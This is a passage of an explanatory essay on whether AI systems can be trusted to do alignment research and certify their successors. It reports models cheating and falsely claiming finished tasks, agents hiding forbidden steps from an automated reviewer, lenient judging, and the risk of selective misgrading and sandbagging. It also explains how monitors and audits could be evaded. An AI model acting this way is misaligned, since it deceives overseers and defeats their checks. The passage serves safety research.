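The tests could be long because the system would work so quickly. If it runs for six months after the handoff at 50 times human speed, it will do the equivalent of 25 years of human work. A trial one-fifth as long would cover five years of work in about five weeks. Greenblatt therefore thinks the main difficulty is judging the work rather than running a long enough test. People might need years to judge five years of conceptual research, and on some questions more time wouldn't give them a reliable answer.

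To find out how much this matters, Greenblatt suggests varying the quality of supervision. A developer could train one version with hurried reviewers and another with careful ones, then have the careful reviewers grade both. If the first version does much worse, it has probably learned to satisfy hurried reviewers, and the second may likewise have learned to satisfy careful ones. If the quality of supervision hardly matters, that is some reason to expect good work where nobody can supervise. Greenblatt would like something like a scaling law for this but doubts that the measurements will be so clean.

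He doesn't expect behavioural tests to give high assurance, because testing the most dangerous actions, such as building a more powerful model, means taking the risk that the test is meant to assess. He also makes the large assumptions that the developer has already ruled out scheming, tampering with the training data, and models that behave differently because they recognise a test. He thinks undetected scheming would probably be most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare.

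A developer could defer to AI systems on only some kinds of work. It could let them run experiments and interpret the results while people keep control of strategy, then hand over strategy once a later system is good enough. Partial deference fits the evidence on graders, whose accuracy varies greatly from task to task. It also gives the developer a chance to notice failures in one kind of work before handing over the next.

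The first system doesn't have to be perfect if it makes its successors better. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points that would lead to this the Basin of Good Deference. A system inside it would notice its own weaknesses, correct them in the next model, and hold back when it couldn't. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. With a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems manage the risks at over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over competitors. No experiment has tested this estimate yet.

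### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think such a chain could fail even if the agents doing the research never scheme. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a plan much like iterated handoff:

1. The developer starts with Agent 0, which it has confirmed is not scheming.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers study how to align Agent 1. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
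3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2.
4. The agents do more of the work in each round, and eventually they write the assessments too.

Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to assess its safety using substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of internal activations. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that people's judgement of it is systematically flawed.

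An agent that learns from human approval will learn to produce work that people approve. This removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose agents write 100 flawed studies. In 80, the flaw is obvious and reviewers catch it 90% of the time. In the other 20 it is subtle and they catch it 10% of the time. Now suppose that training on the reviewers' verdicts removes three-quarters of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones:

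| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed studies | 100 | 40 |
| Caught by reviewers | 74 | 20 |
| Missed, with an obvious flaw | 8 | 2 |
| Missed, with a subtle flaw | 18 | 18 |

The number of flawed studies that the reviewers miss has fallen only from 26 to 20. But they find 73% fewer flawed studies, so they may conclude that the research has become much more reliable.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI research may be harder to check than human research. Agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. They also produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. And a solution for superintelligence might depend on an argument that people can't follow.

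Other sciences have similar problems and usually recover. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to drop the idea. Their belief lasted decades and did little harm, but a single wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

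Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests on impossible programming tasks as evidence that current models produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task 29% of the time. These figures show that models under pressure will pass off bad work as good. But they count only what the testers caught, so they give little evidence of how common undetectable errors are, and that part of the argument is still a prediction.

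### Five studies with the same flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The next agent looks very safe to readers who treat the papers as independent, but all ten may fail together if the theory is wrong.

A smaller example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents run five safety studies. Each study passes a harmless model 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, so a pass is three times as likely for a harmless model. All five studies pass it. If the studies are independent,

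odds that it is harmless = (0.8 / 0.2) × 3⁵ = 972 to 1

which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%.

But all five studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is false, and that a scheming model would then behave well in every study, passing as often as a harmless one. The probabilities of five passes become:

P(five passes | harmless) = 0.9⁵ = 0.590

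P(five passes | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.061

A harmless model is now 9.6 times as likely as a scheming one to pass five times, instead of 243 times. The chance that the model is scheming is about 2.5%, roughly 25 times the first estimate.

| Studies, all passed | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
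| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

Going from five studies to ten hardly helps. It would be better to spend the money investigating the assumption they share. If that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the original five studies would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.35%. But the developer would first have to notice the assumption, and a reviewer who checks each study separately for mistakes will find none.

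The example is easier than a real case because it gives the developer the probability that the assumption fails. In practice that probability is also a judgement, and the agents may be making it. If Agent N and the human reviewers all take the assumption for granted, the assessment will report 0.1%.

Relying on a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent chooses them, the developer has to trust its choice. Safety engineers in other fields map which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest adapting these maps, though a map can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of.

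### Replies from the supporters of automation

Clymer, Carlsmith and Greenblatt anticipated parts of the institute's May 2026 paper. One answer is Clymer's comparison with human researchers, who also share assumptions and would also have to combine evidence that isn't independent. If AI agents combine such evidence no worse than people do, replacing people with them adds no risk.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same weaknesses, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. If they are right, a developer could easily get Clymer's comparison wrong. It would compare only the errors it found, and it would miss more of them in the AI work, which would then look better than it is. Checking samples of the agents' records wouldn't solve this, because every sample in the five-study example would pass.

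Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they watch whether a number improves. In the second, which he calls normal science, they run experiments and test predictions. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. He would then use huge amounts of that research to improve the methods for checking conceptual work.

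He also distinguishes automating research from handing it off. An AI system could do safety research as well as the best people while people supervised it and stepped in only when they saw a problem. A developer could get much of the speed this way without relying entirely on the system's judgement.

This answer is good for individual experiments but weaker for the assessment that combines them. Carlsmith himself says that making a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual work because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do that part without much AI help, at least for the first expert-level research system. Combining the evidence gets harder as there is more of it and as the agents' work becomes less familiar to the reviewers.

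He expects commercial pressure to help, since companies also need to evaluate work in biology or product design that has no simple score. But such work usually gets tested eventually, by whether the drug works or the product sells. Greenblatt similarly argues, in discussing deference, that companies have strong reasons to fix problems that show up quickly in their products, but much weaker ones to improve a model's judgement on questions where nobody finds out who was right.

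Greenblatt's experiments with weaker and stronger supervision address the institute's concern most directly, because they could show whether a system has learned to exploit its reviewers. But they require better reviewers to do the checking, and there may be none for a final assessment of a more capable successor. The developer would then have to extrapolate beyond the last point it could measure. Greenblatt's basin has a similar difficulty. A system can improve its successors only if it can tell which changes are improvements, and he accepts that it may not know how much effort its own weaknesses call for.

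The institute's researchers suggest experiments that would replace some of this argument with data. One would test how well agents forecast sets of related events, where treating each event as independent gives the wrong answer. Another would give agents the records of a research project that finished after their training data ends and check whether they reach the right conclusion. In a third, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. A developer could use this design to plant a false assumption in five otherwise sound studies and see whether the agent's risk estimate goes up.

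### Accurate grading and faithful grading

All of this assumes that the grader is trying to give the right answer, which accuracy tests can't establish. Suppose one grader always gives its honest verdict, and another does so except when it is certifying its own successor. The two will give identical verdicts on any test that doesn't include such a certification, however many items it has.

Statistics can help if the grader misbehaves at random. If it gives 1,000 verdicts and all are honest, we can be 95% confident that it misgrades on purpose less than about 0.3% of the time. But this holds only if the 1,000 items are a random sample of those it will really grade and it can't tell that they are a test. A scheming grader would choose when to misgrade, and might need to do so only once, on the assessment that matters most.

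An accuracy test could also miss milder forms of unfaithful grading. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that one judge graded more leniently when the prompt mentioned deployment, though their study doesn't show that the judge misgraded on purpose.

Models can also deceive graders. When Anthropic had AI agents do alignment research, an automated reviewer had to approve each method before it ran. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of cases and excluded them. In some of these cases, the agents had hidden a forbidden step from the reviewer. Those agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing suggests that they had a longer-term plan. But the cases show why a reviewer's approval is weak evidence when the agent that did the work benefits from being approved.

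People judge a human colleague's research by more than the work itself. Carlsmith points out that a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Developers can look for it by studying the system's behaviour across many situations and examining its internal activations. A scheming system could distort the behavioural evidence, and perhaps the internal evidence too if it can influence its activations. It could also do worse research than it is capable of, which is hard to detect when nobody knows how good the research could have been.

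Random audits are the simplest protection when people can still tell whether a verdict is right. The grader commits to its verdicts on real work before someone chooses which ones to check. The grader can't behave well just for the test, because any real verdict might be checked. This works for code review or exam marking, but not for a full handoff, where people can no longer judge the verdicts.

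Clymer suggests having AI systems audit each other instead. In an ordinary monitoring system, a monitor that has stopped reporting problems may go unnoticed, and another agent can wait indefinitely before attacking. He would have other models regularly test the monitor with fake attacks. If 5% of the items are fake attacks, a monitor that has stopped flagging anything has a less than 5% chance of going undetected over the next 60 items. Several models would then have to fail at about the same time for a real attack to succeed. But the monitor must not be able to tell fake attacks from real ones, or it could flag the fakes and let the real ones through.

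If a developer catches a model scheming and trains it until the warning signs disappear, the model may only learn to hide them. In a discussion of Clymer's plan, one critic said that every such plan he had seen fails at this point. Another participant suggested using the detector only to accept or reject finished models, rather than in training. The developer would discard a model that failed and train a new one by a different method. This selects much less strongly for models that evade the detector, but a developer who rejects enough models will eventually find one that passes because the detector missed its scheming.

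### What companies and outside reviewers do now

AI companies haven't handed off their safety assessments in Clymer's sense, but they already rely on judgements that are hard to check. Anthropic used a staff survey in assessing Claude Opus 4.6, which Bowkis and colleagues cite as an early, informal example of people combining evidence about a model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also says that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

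The review led to changes. METR wrote one version about the report as it stood in late April and another that accounted for revisions it expected Anthropic to make. Neither covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, because the report's claims only covered models up to Opus 4.6. Even a careful outside review can therefore be limited to a model that the company has already surpassed.

In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) welcomed how much Anthropic disclosed in its 186-page risk report of August 2026, some of it alarming, provided that the company hadn't left out the worst. The same condition applies to any outside review, because a reviewer can find a bad argument in a report much more easily than a missing fact.

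In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so models were helping to measure how much of the work models did. If the same method produced both figures, the February figure is too low for the models to have credited Claude with much human-led work then, and most of the rise is probably real. But their ratings may have become more generous since, especially if people and Claude increasingly work on the same tasks. Anthropic could check by having staff rate a random sample of those tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

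METR's November 2026 review found that the August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. This error affects the safety assessments as well as the forecasts. Suppose human reviewers need eight weeks to assess each model, and a new one arrives every sixteen. If development became three times as fast, a new model would arrive about every five weeks, before the reviewers had finished the last one. The company would then have to slow down, hire more reviewers or let AI systems do more of the assessment.
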